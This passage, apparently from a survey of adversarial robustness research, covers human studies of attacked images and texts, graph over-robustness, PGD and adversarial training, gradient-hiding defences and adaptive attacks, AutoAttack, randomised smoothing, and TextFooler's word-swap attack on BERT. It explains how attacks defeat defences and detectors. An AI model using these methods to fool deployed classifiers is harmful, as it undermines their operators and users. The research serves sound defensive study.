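If people could correctly name every attacked image that the model got right, their average accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46 per cent. A program with human-level vision would then also score about 90 per cent, and its errors on the remaining tenth would be counted as a weakness. Excluding the invalid images raises the model's accuracy from 73.71 to 79.49 per cent.

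These numbers are rough. The raters were only three colleagues and a chatbot, and they knew what the study was about. The model's clean accuracy was 93.68 per cent, so it got about 632 of the 2,629 images wrong before any attack. Some of those were probably hard for people too, so an image that raters called invalid wasn't necessarily made invalid by the attack. But the raters also classified the unattacked versions, and each did at least 21 per cent better on those, so the attack itself had a substantial effect.

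*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) offers some informal support. It describes a lecture audience that saw two images altered within the same limit of 8/255, chose from a short list of classes and picked the model's wrong answer. A robust model's agreement with people on images within the limit is also little evidence that it will agree with them on images outside it. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) used pictures designed to make two robust models disagree. Each model agreed with people only about half the time, although people largely agreed with one another.

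### Text: readers who disagree with the original label

A changed word is always visible, so text has no equivalent of shifting a pixel's brightness by two steps. Most attacks on text classifiers replace words with supposed synonyms, or with other words that fit the sentence, until the classifier's output changes. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019) found that few of the works it reviewed had taken care to ensure that the edits left the correct output unchanged.

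Morris and colleagues proposed four requirements: the meaning stays the same, the grammar stays correct, few characters change, and a reader doesn't suspect tampering. Which of them apply depends on the adversary. For example, good grammar matters to someone who wants to get a copied essay past a plagiarism checker.

"Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language" examined two well-known attacks, TextFooler and GeneticAttack, both presented as preserving a text's meaning. In one film review, TextFooler changed "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The classifier's answer changed from positive to negative, and a human reader's might have too. Human judges rated how far they agreed that the changes preserved meaning, with 4 out of 5 meaning "agree". TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70.

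Next, Morris and colleagues kept TextFooler's search but tightened its rules. Replacement words had to be much closer in meaning, the whole sentence had to stay very similar according to an automatic measure, and a grammar checker had to find no new errors. The judges' average rating rose to about 4. On five datasets, the attack's success rate fell from 85–95 per cent to 5–15 per cent.

The classifiers may still fail on many harmless rewordings that the experiment didn't test, because strict similarity thresholds also exclude many good paraphrases and the search only swapped single words. The experiment does show that comparing success rates is of little use unless the attacks follow the same rules. TextFooler had appeared to beat GeneticAttack, but under equal rules GeneticAttack's search succeeded more often, although it needed at least 40 times as many queries to the model.

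Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text*, ran a much larger study, with 378 participants, nine attacks and three datasets of film and business reviews. Each participant labelled five altered and five unaltered reviews as positive or negative, without seeing two versions of the same review. Participants gave 28.14 per cent of the altered texts a different label from the original.

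But people also disagreed with the label of 11.22 per cent of the unaltered texts. The attacks therefore account for a difference of about 17 percentage points, and the rest is ordinary disagreement about reviews. How many texts lost their label depends on what the attacks did to them. Suppose that a share *s* of the altered texts switched cleanly from one sentiment to the other, and that readers disputed the correct label as often as they did for unaltered texts. Then

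0.8878 × (1 − s) + 0.1122 × s = 0.7186,

which gives *s* ≈ 0.22. If the damaged texts instead became so muddled that readers had to guess, readers would pick the original label half the time, and *s* would be about 0.44. Some guessing is likely, because participants rated the altered texts as less clear than the unaltered ones, at 2.60 against 3.44 on a four-point scale.

Participants also judged whether a computer had altered each text. They suspected 60.33 per cent of the altered texts and 21.43 per cent of the unaltered ones. The results for single attacks show how little this has to do with label preservation:

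| Attack | Original label given (%) | Judged computer-altered (%) |
|---|---|---|
| IGA | 87.5 | 59.1 |
| Kuleshov | 86.8 | 63.9 |
| TextFooler | 85.9 | 61.5 |
| FGA | 84.2 | 46.5 |
| PWWS | 74.8 | 65.5 |
| BERTAttack | 71.1 | 63.9 |
| PSO | 63.5 | 68.5 |
| BAE | 55.4 | 50.6 |
| CLARE | 55.4 | 55.9 |
| *Unaltered texts* | 88.8 | 21.4 |

The top four attacks did not differ significantly from unaltered text in how often people gave the original label, but people suspected three of them about 60 per cent of the time. That is a serious drawback for a spammer who has to look genuine, but it doesn't matter to a researcher testing whether a classifier understands reviews. BAE and CLARE raised less suspicion than most, but readers gave the original label barely more often than chance. This may be because both use a language model to propose words that fit a gap, and "good" and "terrible" often fit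 the same gap.

TextFooler seems to do well here and badly in the study by Morris and colleagues, but the two studies measured different things. A review can lose much of its meaning and still be clearly negative. For a sentiment classifier, the relevant test is whether the correct label stays the same, and requiring unchanged meaning would exclude many fair examples.

The study by Dyrmishi and colleagues is limited to sentiment in reviews of up to 50 words. It also sampled light and heavy alterations equally, although an attack may produce mostly light ones. This sampling probably affects the findings on labels less than those on suspicion, since the number of altered words had no measurable effect on whether readers kept the original label.

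Automatic checks are a weak replacement for readers. Participants found new grammatical errors in 40.6 per cent of the altered texts, while a grammar checker found errors in only 17.7 per cent. Newer work still depends on such checks. In *LBA*, Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026) guide their attack with automatic scores for similarity, grammar and fluency, and use a large language model to assess the finished texts. Using a model is much cheaper than recruiting 378 people, but its assessments also need checking for errors.

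### Graphs: when two edges are a large change

A graph consists of nodes and the edges that connect them. In a citation network, for example, each node is a paper, each edge is a citation and the label is the paper's topic. A *graph neural network* (GNN) classifies a node by repeatedly combining its features, such as the words in the paper, with those of its neighbours. The budget usually limits how many edges an adversary may add or remove.

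Changing two edges in a graph with thousands can greatly alter a single node's connections, because many nodes have only a few neighbours. If a node has two neighbours, an adversary with a budget of two changes can disconnect it or double its number of neighbours. With four changes, the adversary can replace both neighbours. Budgets for the entire graph can be looser still. Cora, a standard citation dataset, has 5,278 edges, so a budget of 5 per cent allows 263 changes, and the adversary can concentrate them all on a few nodes.

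Some researchers also require the attack to preserve overall statistics, such as how many nodes have one neighbour, two neighbours and so on. Gosch and colleagues point out that this guarantees little. Somebody could repeatedly swap the endpoints of two random edges until none of the original connections remained, without changing how many neighbours any node has.

The experiment used graphs generated by a known random process to find out when the correct class changes. Each training graph had 1,000 nodes in two classes. Two nodes had a 0.63 per cent chance of being linked if they were in the same class and a 0.15 per cent chance if they were in different classes. Every node also had 21 numerical features drawn at random around an average for its class. K, the distance between the two averages in standard deviations of the noise, determined how much the features revealed about a node's class.

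Because the recipe is known, the probability of each class given everything visible is known too. The rule that always picks the more probable class is the *Bayes classifier*. No other rule makes fewer errors on average, and Gosch and colleagues used it as their reference. A neighbour from class A multiplies the odds in favour of A by about 0.63/0.15 = 4.2, and a neighbour from class B divides them by 4.2. With features ignored, a node with two A neighbours belongs to A with odds of about 17.6 to 1, or a probability of 95 per cent. If an adversary adds two B neighbours, the odds become even. A third makes B the better answer, with a probability of 81 per cent, so a GNN is right to switch to B at that point.

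The researchers then connected each test node to nodes of the other class and counted how often the correct class changed:

| Edges added | K = 1 | K = 3 | K = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 1.9% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 25.7% | 6.2% | 0.7% |
| 4 | 66.6% | 25.7% | 3.4% |
| As many as the node already had | 55.4% | 21.9% | 3.2% |
| Two more than it already had | 99.4% | 51.7% | 9.1% |

At K = 5, the features alone give the correct class 99.3 per cent of the time, so the edges hardly matter. At K = 1, the features alone give it 68.4 per cent of the time, and using the edges as well raises this to 91.7 per cent. For almost every node at K = 1, a budget of two more edges than the node already had allows at least one graph in which the node's correct class is different. This doesn't mean that most graphs within the budget change the correct class, and the same budget also allows genuine adversarial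 examples.

Gosch and colleagues also measured how much of a GNN's apparent robustness is over-robustness, meaning that the model keeps its answer after the correct class has changed. The share they found depended heavily on the attack. At K = 0.5, with a budget equal to the node's number of neighbours, it was 30.3 per cent for a graph convolutional network, one of the most common kinds of GNN, under a deliberately weak attack. This attack links the node to those members of the other class whose features most resemble its own. Under Nettack, a stronger attack designed to fool the model, the share fell to 11.4 per cent.

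A network that ignores edges gives the same output however an adversary alters them. It set the upper limit for the weak attack, and all the GNNs came close to it. Combining the GNN with *label propagation*, which spreads the known labels along the edges, reduced the share from 30.3 to 20.9 per cent without lowering accuracy. The researchers also found that over-robustness did not change which models ranked as most robust if the attack was strong enough, but the ranking could change considerably with weak attacks.

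Real graphs have no recipe, so they have no Bayes classifier. On Cora-ML, a version of the citation data, the median paper with a single neighbour kept its predicted topic through more than ten added edges. Gosch and colleagues conjecture that the most resistant predictions are over-robust. However, a paper's text might identify its topic so clearly that ten misleading citations should not matter, as is the case at K = 5.

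Defended models often lose clean accuracy, and some theorists have argued that accuracy and robustness must conflict. Using their own definitions of adversarial and over-robust examples, Gosch and colleagues proved that the two need not conflict when a model classifies one new node added to a fully labelled graph. They add the ordinary error rate to the rates at which an adversary can find adversarial and over-robust examples, with any non-negative weights on the last two. The Bayes classifier has the lowest possible ordinary error, and its other two rates are zero because they measure disagreement with a reference classifier, which is the Bayes classifier itself. Any model that minimises the total must therefore match the Bayes classifier's ordinary accuracy. Suggala and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion for independent examples, such as separate images.

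The proof assumes that the reference is the Bayes classifier and that the models under consideration include a Bayes classifier. It doesn't show that training will find one, and Gosch and colleagues leave open whether common GNNs can represent one. The proof also doesn't cover tests that score a model against the original label after the correct answer has changed. Accuracy and robustness can still conflict under that scoring, because it counts some correct answers as errors.

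## Images: finding, resisting and ruling out adversarial examples

Most research on images limits the change to each colour value, usually to 8/255 on CIFAR-10, even though some changes within that limit alter what people see. A model's robust accuracy is the share of test images it classifies correctly under every allowed change. Nobody can compute this exactly for a large network. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, note that the calculation is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, so there is probably no efficient general method. Researchers can only set bounds on robust accuracy. An attack gives an upper bound, because every adversarial example it finds is an error, but it may miss others. A certificate gives a lower bound, because every image it covers is safe from all allowed changes, but it may fail to cover other images that are also safe.

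### Projected gradient descent

The standard attack is *projected gradient descent* (PGD), which repeats the gradient-sign step described earlier and pulls the image back whenever it leaves the budget. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran it as follows:

1. Start from a random point within the budget around the original image.
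2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the current image.
3. Move every colour value by a small fixed step in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If a value is now further from its original than the budget allows, set it to the nearest allowed value.
5. Return to step 2, and stop after a fixed number of rounds.

With α for the step size and Π for the correction in step 4, one round is

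next image = Π(x + α · sign(∇ₓ J))

Suppose a colour value is 100 on the scale from 0 to 255, the budget is 8 and the step is 2. The random start puts the value at 105. If the loss rises with this value, the next two steps take it to 107 and then to 109, which is over the limit of 108, so the attack sets it to 108. By then the rest of the image has changed too, and the loss may now rise as this value falls, in which case the next step takes it down to 106. The one-step attack computes all the signs once, at the original image, so it can't make such corrections.

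PGD searches for a higher loss by following the gradient, so it can get stuck at a local maximum below the highest one. To see how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of a handful of images. The runs ended far apart but at almost the same loss, with no outliers. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better, so a network that withstands PGD should withstand all of them. The conjecture depends on the gradient being a useful guide to the loss, and many later defences made it an unreliable one.

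### Training against the attack

Mądry and colleagues used the same search to train networks. Ordinary training looks for the weights θ that give the lowest average loss on the training images. Adversarial training looks for the weights that give the lowest average *worst-case* loss:

minimise over θ: the average over images x of [ the maximum over allowed changes δ of J(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here y is the correct label. The inner maximisation is an attack and the outer minimisation is training. For each batch of images, the program runs PGD against the current network, keeps the original labels and adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered images. It then runs PGD on the next batch against the updated network. Danskin's theorem justifies this for smooth functions, because it shows that a small change of weights that lowers the loss at the worst-case image also lowers the worst-case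 loss. Real networks are not smooth everywhere and PGD finds only an approximate maximum, but the loss under attack still fell steadily in the experiments.

On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained a network with seven PGD steps per image. Its clean accuracy was 87.3 per cent, compared with 95.2 for an ordinarily trained network of the same design. Its robust accuracy was 56.1 per cent under the one-step attack, 50.0 under seven steps of PGD and 45.8 under twenty. Any robustness figure therefore has to be reported with the attack used to measure it. Adversarial examples made for an ordinarily trained copy of the network lowered its accuracy only to 86.0 per cent.

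Networks trained on one-step examples at this budget learned to handle those examples but had no resistance to PGD. Small networks trained against PGD on MNIST gave every image the same label, although the same networks learned to read digits with ordinary training. Mądry and colleagues explain the small networks' failure by the shape of the boundary between classes. A simple boundary may be enough to separate the original images, but a boundary that also separates all their allowed altered versions has to bend more, and only a larger network can represent it.

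The main drawback is computing time, since every step of the attack requires another forward and backward pass through the network. With the ten steps now common on CIFAR-10, each training update takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one, according to Bartoldson and colleagues.

Adversarial training also overfits. Ordinary deep networks can usually train for a long time without getting worse on test images, but Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* that adversarially trained networks do get worse. On CIFAR-10, the test error under attack reached its minimum of 43.2 per cent about halfway through training and rose to 51.4 per cent by the end. On ImageNet it rose from 62.7 to 85.5 per cent. Over the same period, the networks kept getting better at resisting attacks on their training images.

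Rice and colleagues reported that stopping plain PGD training early could match virtually all the recent improvements on it. TRADES, a variant that balances ordinary accuracy against robustness with an adjustable weight, had an error of 43.4 per cent under the same attack, which researchers had regarded as a large improvement over plain PGD training. Plain PGD training stopped at the best moment had an error of 43.2 per cent. Rice and colleagues picked that moment using the test images, which makes the result look slightly better than it should, but the TRADES figure depended on the same practice.

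The overfitting seems to come mainly from a shortage of images. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) added 20 million generated CIFAR-10-like images to the training data. The network then performed best at the end of training, rather than less than a quarter of the way through.

### Defences that hid the gradient

Adversarial training took a lot of computation and still left more than half of the attacked images misclassified, so researchers were eager for alternatives. Many seemed to do much better, but most of these only made the gradient useless to an attacker.

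Suppose a defence rounds every brightness value to the nearest multiple of 16 before the network sees the image. A very small change to a value usually leaves the rounded value unchanged, so the computed gradient is zero and PGD stays where it started. But the network itself is as vulnerable as before. An attacker can still run the image through the rounding, but compute the gradient as if the rounding left values unchanged. This gradient is slightly wrong but accurate enough for PGD to use.

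Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) introduced this technique in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, along with others for different kinds of hidden gradient. For example, if a defence adds randomness, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws. The three researchers tested nine defences that a leading conference had accepted that year and that were said to resist white-box attacks. Seven relied on hidden gradients. The new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly, reducing four of the seven to zero accuracy. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, one of the two defences that did not hide the gradient, kept an accuracy of 47 per cent.

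Athalye and colleagues also listed five warning signs that a defence is hiding its gradient. The first two are a one-step attack that works better than one with many steps, and a black-box attack that works better than a white-box one, although the white-box attacker knows strictly more. The third is an attack with an unlimited budget that fails. Such an attack should always succeed, because it can turn every picture the same grey, so a model that survives it has probably stopped the search from working. The last two are random sampling that finds errors PGD misses, and a larger budget that does not help the attacker. Researchers began to treat the absence of these signs as proof that a defence was sound. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) objected that the signs don't cover every way of hiding a gradient, which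 Athalye and colleagues had also said when they proposed them.

An *adaptive attack* is designed with knowledge of the defence it targets. The share of new defences tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) attacked thirteen recent defences and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one, although the original papers had tested almost all of them with adaptive attacks. They needed no new techniques, and their attacks were simpler than those in the original papers. Many of those papers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one.

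An attacker can get past a detector of adversarial examples by picking an ordinary picture of another class and altering the input until one of the network's inner layers responds to both in the same way. The detector then finds nothing unusual. Tramèr and colleagues also found that several defences made adversarial training worse when combined with it. If a defence stops the attack used in training from finding adversarial examples, the network never learns to resist them.

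### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated. In the same year, Croce and Hein published an automatic test called AutoAttack in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (2020), and proposed it as the minimum test that any new defence should pass.

AutoAttack corrects two faults in PGD. One is the fixed step size, which AutoAttack replaces with a step that starts at twice the budget and halves whenever progress stalls. The other is the usual loss, whose gradient can vanish through rounding. If a network gives the correct class a score 5 higher than its only rival, the rival's probability is about 0.7 per cent, and the gradient is small but usable. Multiplying all the network's scores by 100 leaves every decision the same, but it widens the gap to 500 and reduces the rival's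 probability to about 7 × 10⁻²¹⁸. The computer rounds that to zero, so the gradient becomes zero too. One published CIFAR-10 defence looked robust largely for this reason, and dividing its scores by a constant was enough to reveal its weakness. AutoAttack includes a loss that divides the gap between the top two scores by the gap between the first and third, so multiplying all the scores by a constant does not affect this loss.

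The full test runs four attacks in turn, each on the images where the earlier ones failed. Two are versions of the improved PGD. The third looks for the smallest change that alters the model's answer, and the fourth uses no gradients and tries up to 5,000 altered versions of each image. Croce and Hein applied the test to more than 50 models from 35 papers. In all but two cases, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported, and for 13 models the difference was more than 10 percentage points.

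RobustBench is a public ranking based on AutoAttack. Its rules exclude models that have zero gradients, behave randomly or run their own optimisation on each input. Croce and colleagues chose these rules because no standard attack is reliable on such models. This also resolves most of the apparent disagreement with Tramèr and colleagues, since an automatic test is adequate for the narrow class of models that remains. When a warning flag suggests that the test has failed even there, RobustBench invites people to submit adaptive attacks. The disadvantage is that the rules also exclude sound defences of these unusual kinds.

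The figures for admitted models have held up well. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) attacked the highest-ranked CIFAR-10 models with an independently derived method and got almost the same numbers. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes AutoAttack as the standard tool.

But each ranking covers only one budget. *Auto-ART* (2026) summarises a test of 16 models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths, in which accuracy under the worst attack was below random guessing.

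### Randomised smoothing

Attacks give only an upper limit on a classifier's robustness, which a stronger attack could lower. A lower limit requires a proof that no allowed change to the image alters the answer. In 2019 exact methods of proof could not handle networks beyond a moderate size, and no method that analysed the network itself worked on ImageNet. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) avoided analysing the network. Its classifier makes many copies of the image, adds different random noise to each, runs an ordinary network on all of them and returns the most common answer. The noise is Gaussian, so each colour value changes by a random amount drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, called the noise level.

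Let p be the probability that the network answers "frog" for a noisy copy of the original image. An attacker moves the image by a Euclidean distance r. The proof must show, using only p, that "frog" is still the most common answer for noisy copies of the moved image. It does so by considering the worst possible network with that p.

1. The noisy copies of the original form a round cloud, and the noisy copies of the altered image form an identical cloud whose centre is a distance r away.
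2. The network answers "frog" in some region that contains a share p of the first cloud. In the worst case, this region contains as little of the second cloud as possible.
3. That region must leave out the points that are most typical of the second cloud compared with the first. How typical they are depends only on how far they lie in the direction of the attack, so the worst region is everything on the near side of a flat boundary at right angles to that direction.
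4. Along any single direction, the noise is a bell curve with standard deviation σ. For the near side to hold a share p of the first cloud, the boundary must be at a distance σ × Φ⁻¹(p) from the original image. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse normal function, which converts a share of the bell curve into a number of standard deviations.
5. More than half of the second cloud is on the near side as long as its centre has not reached the boundary.

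The answer therefore cannot change while r is less than the *certified radius*

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

For a noise level of 0.5 and a probability of 0.99, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.326 and the radius is about 1.16. If the attacker moves the image by 0.5, at least 91 per cent of the noisy copies are still frogs. At a distance of 1.0 the guaranteed share is 63 per cent, and at 1.16 it reaches 50. No proof that uses only σ and p can give a larger radius, because the network with the flat boundary really does change its answer just beyond it. (The full theorem uses the probability of the second most common answer as well. This version treats all the other answers as a single rival.)

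Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it. They used 100 noisy copies to guess the winning class and another 100,000 to find a lower bound on p with 99.9 per cent confidence. The number of copies limits the radius. If 100 copies all agree, the lower bound is only 0.933, and at a noise level of 0.5 the radius cannot exceed 0.75. With 100,000 copies, the maximum is about 1.9. Certifying one ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds. An answer without a certificate took 0.15 seconds with 100 copies, but the program gave no answer for 12 per cent of the photographs because the vote was too close.

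The network has to learn from noisy images to do well on them, and more noise leaves less of the picture to recognise. These are the best results on ImageNet at each radius:

| Radius | Clean accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) | Noise level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67 | 49 | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 57 | 37 | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 57 | 19 | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 44 | 12 | 1.00 |

### What a certificate leaves out

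A radius of 1.16 covers any change to a single colour value, even from 0 to 255, but if all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image change, it covers only about 5 steps for each. Changing every value by 8 steps, the usual budget, gives a Euclidean length of 1.74, which is outside the radius. For a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 values, the same radius covers less than one step per value if they all change. Gaussian smoothing certifies only this round region, as *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) explains, and researchers have tried other kinds of noise to certify other shapes.

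Rotations, stickers and visible patterns mostly fall outside the region that a proof covers. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes a "Shadow Attack" that breaks certified defences. If a defence's proof is correct, an attack can succeed only by using changes that the proof doesn't cover.

A certified answer can also be wrong, as it was for the MNIST model described earlier. With smoothing, the guarantee has a small chance of being false, here at most 0.1 per cent per image. It applies to the ideal majority vote, which the deployed program only estimates. Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker can stay inside the radius and bring the vote close to a tie, so that the program often declines to answer, which may be all the attacker wants.

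### Robustness and accuracy in 2026

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), the broadest recent comparison of robust and ordinary models, measures how much clean accuracy each of the 186 adversarially trained models in RobustBench has lost. Papers on robustness rarely report this loss, because they compare new robust models with older ones.

| Images and budget | Most robust model: clean (%) | Most robust model: robust (%) | Best ordinary model (%) | Average loss against the same design (points) |
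|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per value | 93.6 | 75.28 | 99.5 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean length 0.5 | 95.51 | 87.28 | 99.5 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per value | 75.13 | 44.78 | 96.08 | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per value | 78.80 | 62.12 | 91.0 | 8.5 |

CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. The earlier calculation of when a defended model is worth using used the numbers in the first row.

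The comparison with the best ordinary model is useful to someone choosing a model, but it overstates how much accuracy adversarial training loses, since the best ordinary models also have newer designs and often more training data. The last column is fairer because it includes only the 90 models for which Bunzel found the ordinary accuracy of exactly the same design. VanillaBench also gives averages that include approximate matches, but those for CIFAR-100 look wrong. The top model there is listed as 20.21 points below its ordinary counterpart, which would put the counterpart at 95.34 per cent. Bunzel uses that same figure for the same design on CIFAR-10, a much easier task. Some figure captions also contradict the tables. One gives the highest clean accuracy of any robust CIFAR-10 model as 64 per cent, but the average is 87 per cent.

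The newest model in the catalogue dates from 2024. Two years without a new entry may mean that progress has slowed or that researchers have moved on to language models, and we can't tell which from VanillaBench alone.

### More data and larger models

Before that, progress had come largely from scale. The best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 66.56 per cent in 2021 and about 71 per cent in 2023. Bartoldson and colleagues raised it to 73.71 after measuring what each resource contributes. They trained networks with between 6 and 316 million weights on between 5 and 100 million generated images of varying quality, and fitted the results with a formula:

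loss = A / N^a + B / D^b + E

N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and E is the loss that would remain if both were unlimited. A, B, a and b are fitted constants, and image quality affects both B and E.

The fit showed that the previous best network was too large for the amount of data it was trained on. A network with 79 million weights instead of 267 million, trained on more images with the same computing power, was about one point more robust. With good generated images, network size and data should grow at about the same rate.

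The team forecasts that robust accuracy will level off at about 90 per cent even with unlimited resources, close to their estimate of human performance on images attacked in this way. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of 2024. The record model used a little over 10²¹. The forecast is weak evidence of where accuracy will level off, because it extends a curve to a billion times the measured range and all the networks belonged to one family and used one training method. It is more convincing as evidence that scaling up the existing method will not be enough to reach 90 per cent.

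Results for other kinds of change look better. Zimmerli and colleagues found that the success rate of their attacks fell by about 13 percentage points for every tenfold increase in a model's size, largely regardless of how the model had been trained. The rate was close to 50 per cent for a common small network and below 15 per cent for one with over a billion weights. But these attacks were random changes, masks and image corruptions. None used gradients to search for the model's weaknesses, so the trend can't be compared with robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

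### Is the loss of accuracy unavoidable?

Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues argued in 2019 that robustness and accuracy can conflict no matter how much data there is. Their argument uses an artificial task, which *Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023) describes. Each example belongs to class +1 or −1. It has one strong feature, which equals the class 90 per cent of the time and its opposite otherwise, and many weak features, each of which is random noise shifted very slightly toward the class.

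Each of 10,000 weak features has an average of 0.1 times the class and a standard deviation of 1, so any one of them gives the right class only 54 per cent of the time. Their average has a standard deviation of 0.01 and lies ten standard deviations on the correct side of zero, so a classifier that uses it is almost never wrong. An adversary who can shift every feature by 0.2 moves the average from 0.1 to −0.1, and the same classifier is almost always wrong. The strong feature is either 1 or −1, so a shift of 0.2 can't reverse its sign. A classifier that uses only this feature is right 90 per cent of the time, with or without the attack.

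No classifier can have both high clean accuracy and high robust accuracy here. After the attack, a typical example of class +1 looks exactly like one of the unusual examples of class −1 whose strong feature is misleading. Those unusual examples make up 10 per cent of the data, so a classifier with 99 per cent clean accuracy must get at least nine in ten of them right. Each time it does, it gets the matching attacked example wrong, so its robust accuracy can't be higher than 9 per cent.

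The mathematics is sound, but the example shows only that such tasks exist. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) accordingly summarises the result as a conflict under certain data distributions. The conflict also depends on how one scores the attacked examples. The Bayes classifier, which always picks the more probable class, would assign them to the other class, because 10,000 weak clues outweigh one strong one. Under the definitions of Suggala and colleagues and of Gosch and colleagues, the adversary has therefore changed the correct answer, and the conflict disappears. The conflict remains if human perception defines the correct answer and people see only the strong feature, which may well be the case with photographs.

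The opposing case starts from real images. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) measured how far apart the classes are in standard datasets. According to the summary in *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (2022), it found that images of different classes differ by enough that a classifier could be both accurate and robust at the usual budgets. If every cat image differs from every dog image by more than twice the budget, no allowed changes can turn a cat image and a dog image into the same image, so some function labels all the dataset's images correctly, even after they are altered. But this doesn't show that a network could learn such a function from examples. The attacked CIFAR-10 images that fooled people were also within the budget, so a wide gap between the original images doesn't guarantee that every allowed change to a cat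 image leaves it looking like a cat.

*On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (2026) describes another explanation, proposed by Preetum Nakkiran, that accuracy suffers because the available classifiers are too simple to be both accurate and robust. Earlier work that the paper builds on proved that adversarial training amounts to ordinary training plus a penalty on the boundary between classes. Roughly, the penalty grows with the amount of data whose distance from the boundary is within the budget. A model that can't bend its boundary around close examples has to misclassify some of them. The small MNIST networks that gave every digit the same label are an extreme case.

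At least part of the loss in clean accuracy came from limited methods and data. On CIFAR-10, the clean accuracy of the leading robust models rose from 87.3 to over 93 per cent between 2017 and 2024, while their robust accuracy rose from under 46 to over 73 per cent. If the 2017 network had been at a limit, no later model could have improved on both numbers. More data and larger networks have not removed the rest of the loss. Bartoldson and colleagues trained their best network on 300 million different generated images, and it reached 93.68 per cent clean accuracy, still below the 95 to 96 per cent that ordinary networks of similar design reach with the 50,000 original training images. The loss shrinks when the allowed perturbations are smaller, and a later section describes cases where weak adversarial training makes a model more accurate on ordinary images.

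## Text: word substitutions and adversarial tests of understanding

The image attacks described so far all change colour values, most of them by small amounts, but an attacker can't change a word by a small amount in the same way. A language model has a fixed vocabulary and represents each entry with a *word vector*, a list of numbers learned from text. Words that people use in similar ways tend to have similar vectors. An attacker can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to these numbers, but a small step along it nearly always gives a vector that doesn't match any word.

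Suppose each word is a vector of two numbers, with "good" at (1.0, 0.2), "fine" at (0.6, 0.5) and "bad" at (0.9, −0.7). A gradient-sign step of 0.1 moves "good" to (0.9, 0.1). The nearest word is still "good", so turning the result back into text undoes the step. A much larger step could reach another word, but the gradient describes the loss only near the starting point. The larger step may also land on "bad", which changes the correct label. Attackers therefore search among real words or letters.

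### Swapping words until the label changes

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, the best-known search of this kind. The attacker can see the model's confidence scores but not its weights. In this example with invented scores, a classifier gives the review "Charming film with clever dialogue" a positive score of 0.94, and any score below 0.5 counts as negative.

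1. The attack deletes each word in turn to see how much the model relies on it. The score drops to 0.71 without "charming", 0.80 without "clever", 0.91 without "dialogue" and 0.93 without "film". The attack leaves function words such as "with" alone, so it starts with "charming".
2. It lists up to 50 words with the most similar vectors, among them "delightful", "lovely", "endearing", "seductive" and "charm".
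3. It drops "charm", which is a different part of speech. A separate program that compares whole sentences rejects "seductive" because it changes the meaning too much.
4. It tries the remaining words. The score is 0.95 with "delightful", 0.90 with "lovely" and 0.66 with "endearing". None of them makes the review negative, so the attack keeps "endearing", which lowers the score most.
5. It moves on to "clever". The score is 0.58 with "smart", 0.43 with "ingenious" and 0.37 with "crafty". Two of these words change the label, and the attack picks the one that keeps the sentence closest to the original, "ingenious".

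The classifier now labels "Endearing film with ingenious dialogue" negative. The search is *greedy*, meaning it takes the best option at each step and never goes back. It can miss combinations that would have worked, but checking them all is impossible because a 20-word review with 50 substitutes for each word has about 10³⁴ versions. On film reviews averaging that length, TextFooler needed 166 queries to attack BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018.

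The attack reduced BERT's accuracy on these short reviews from 86.0 to 11.5 per cent by changing about one word in six. On longer reviews from the film website IMDB, it reduced accuracy from 90.9 to 13.6 per cent by changing 6 per cent of the words. Most of the drop on the short reviews depended on the ranking step. When Jin and colleagues changed the same share of words in those reviews but picked them at random, accuracy fell only to 68.3 per cent.

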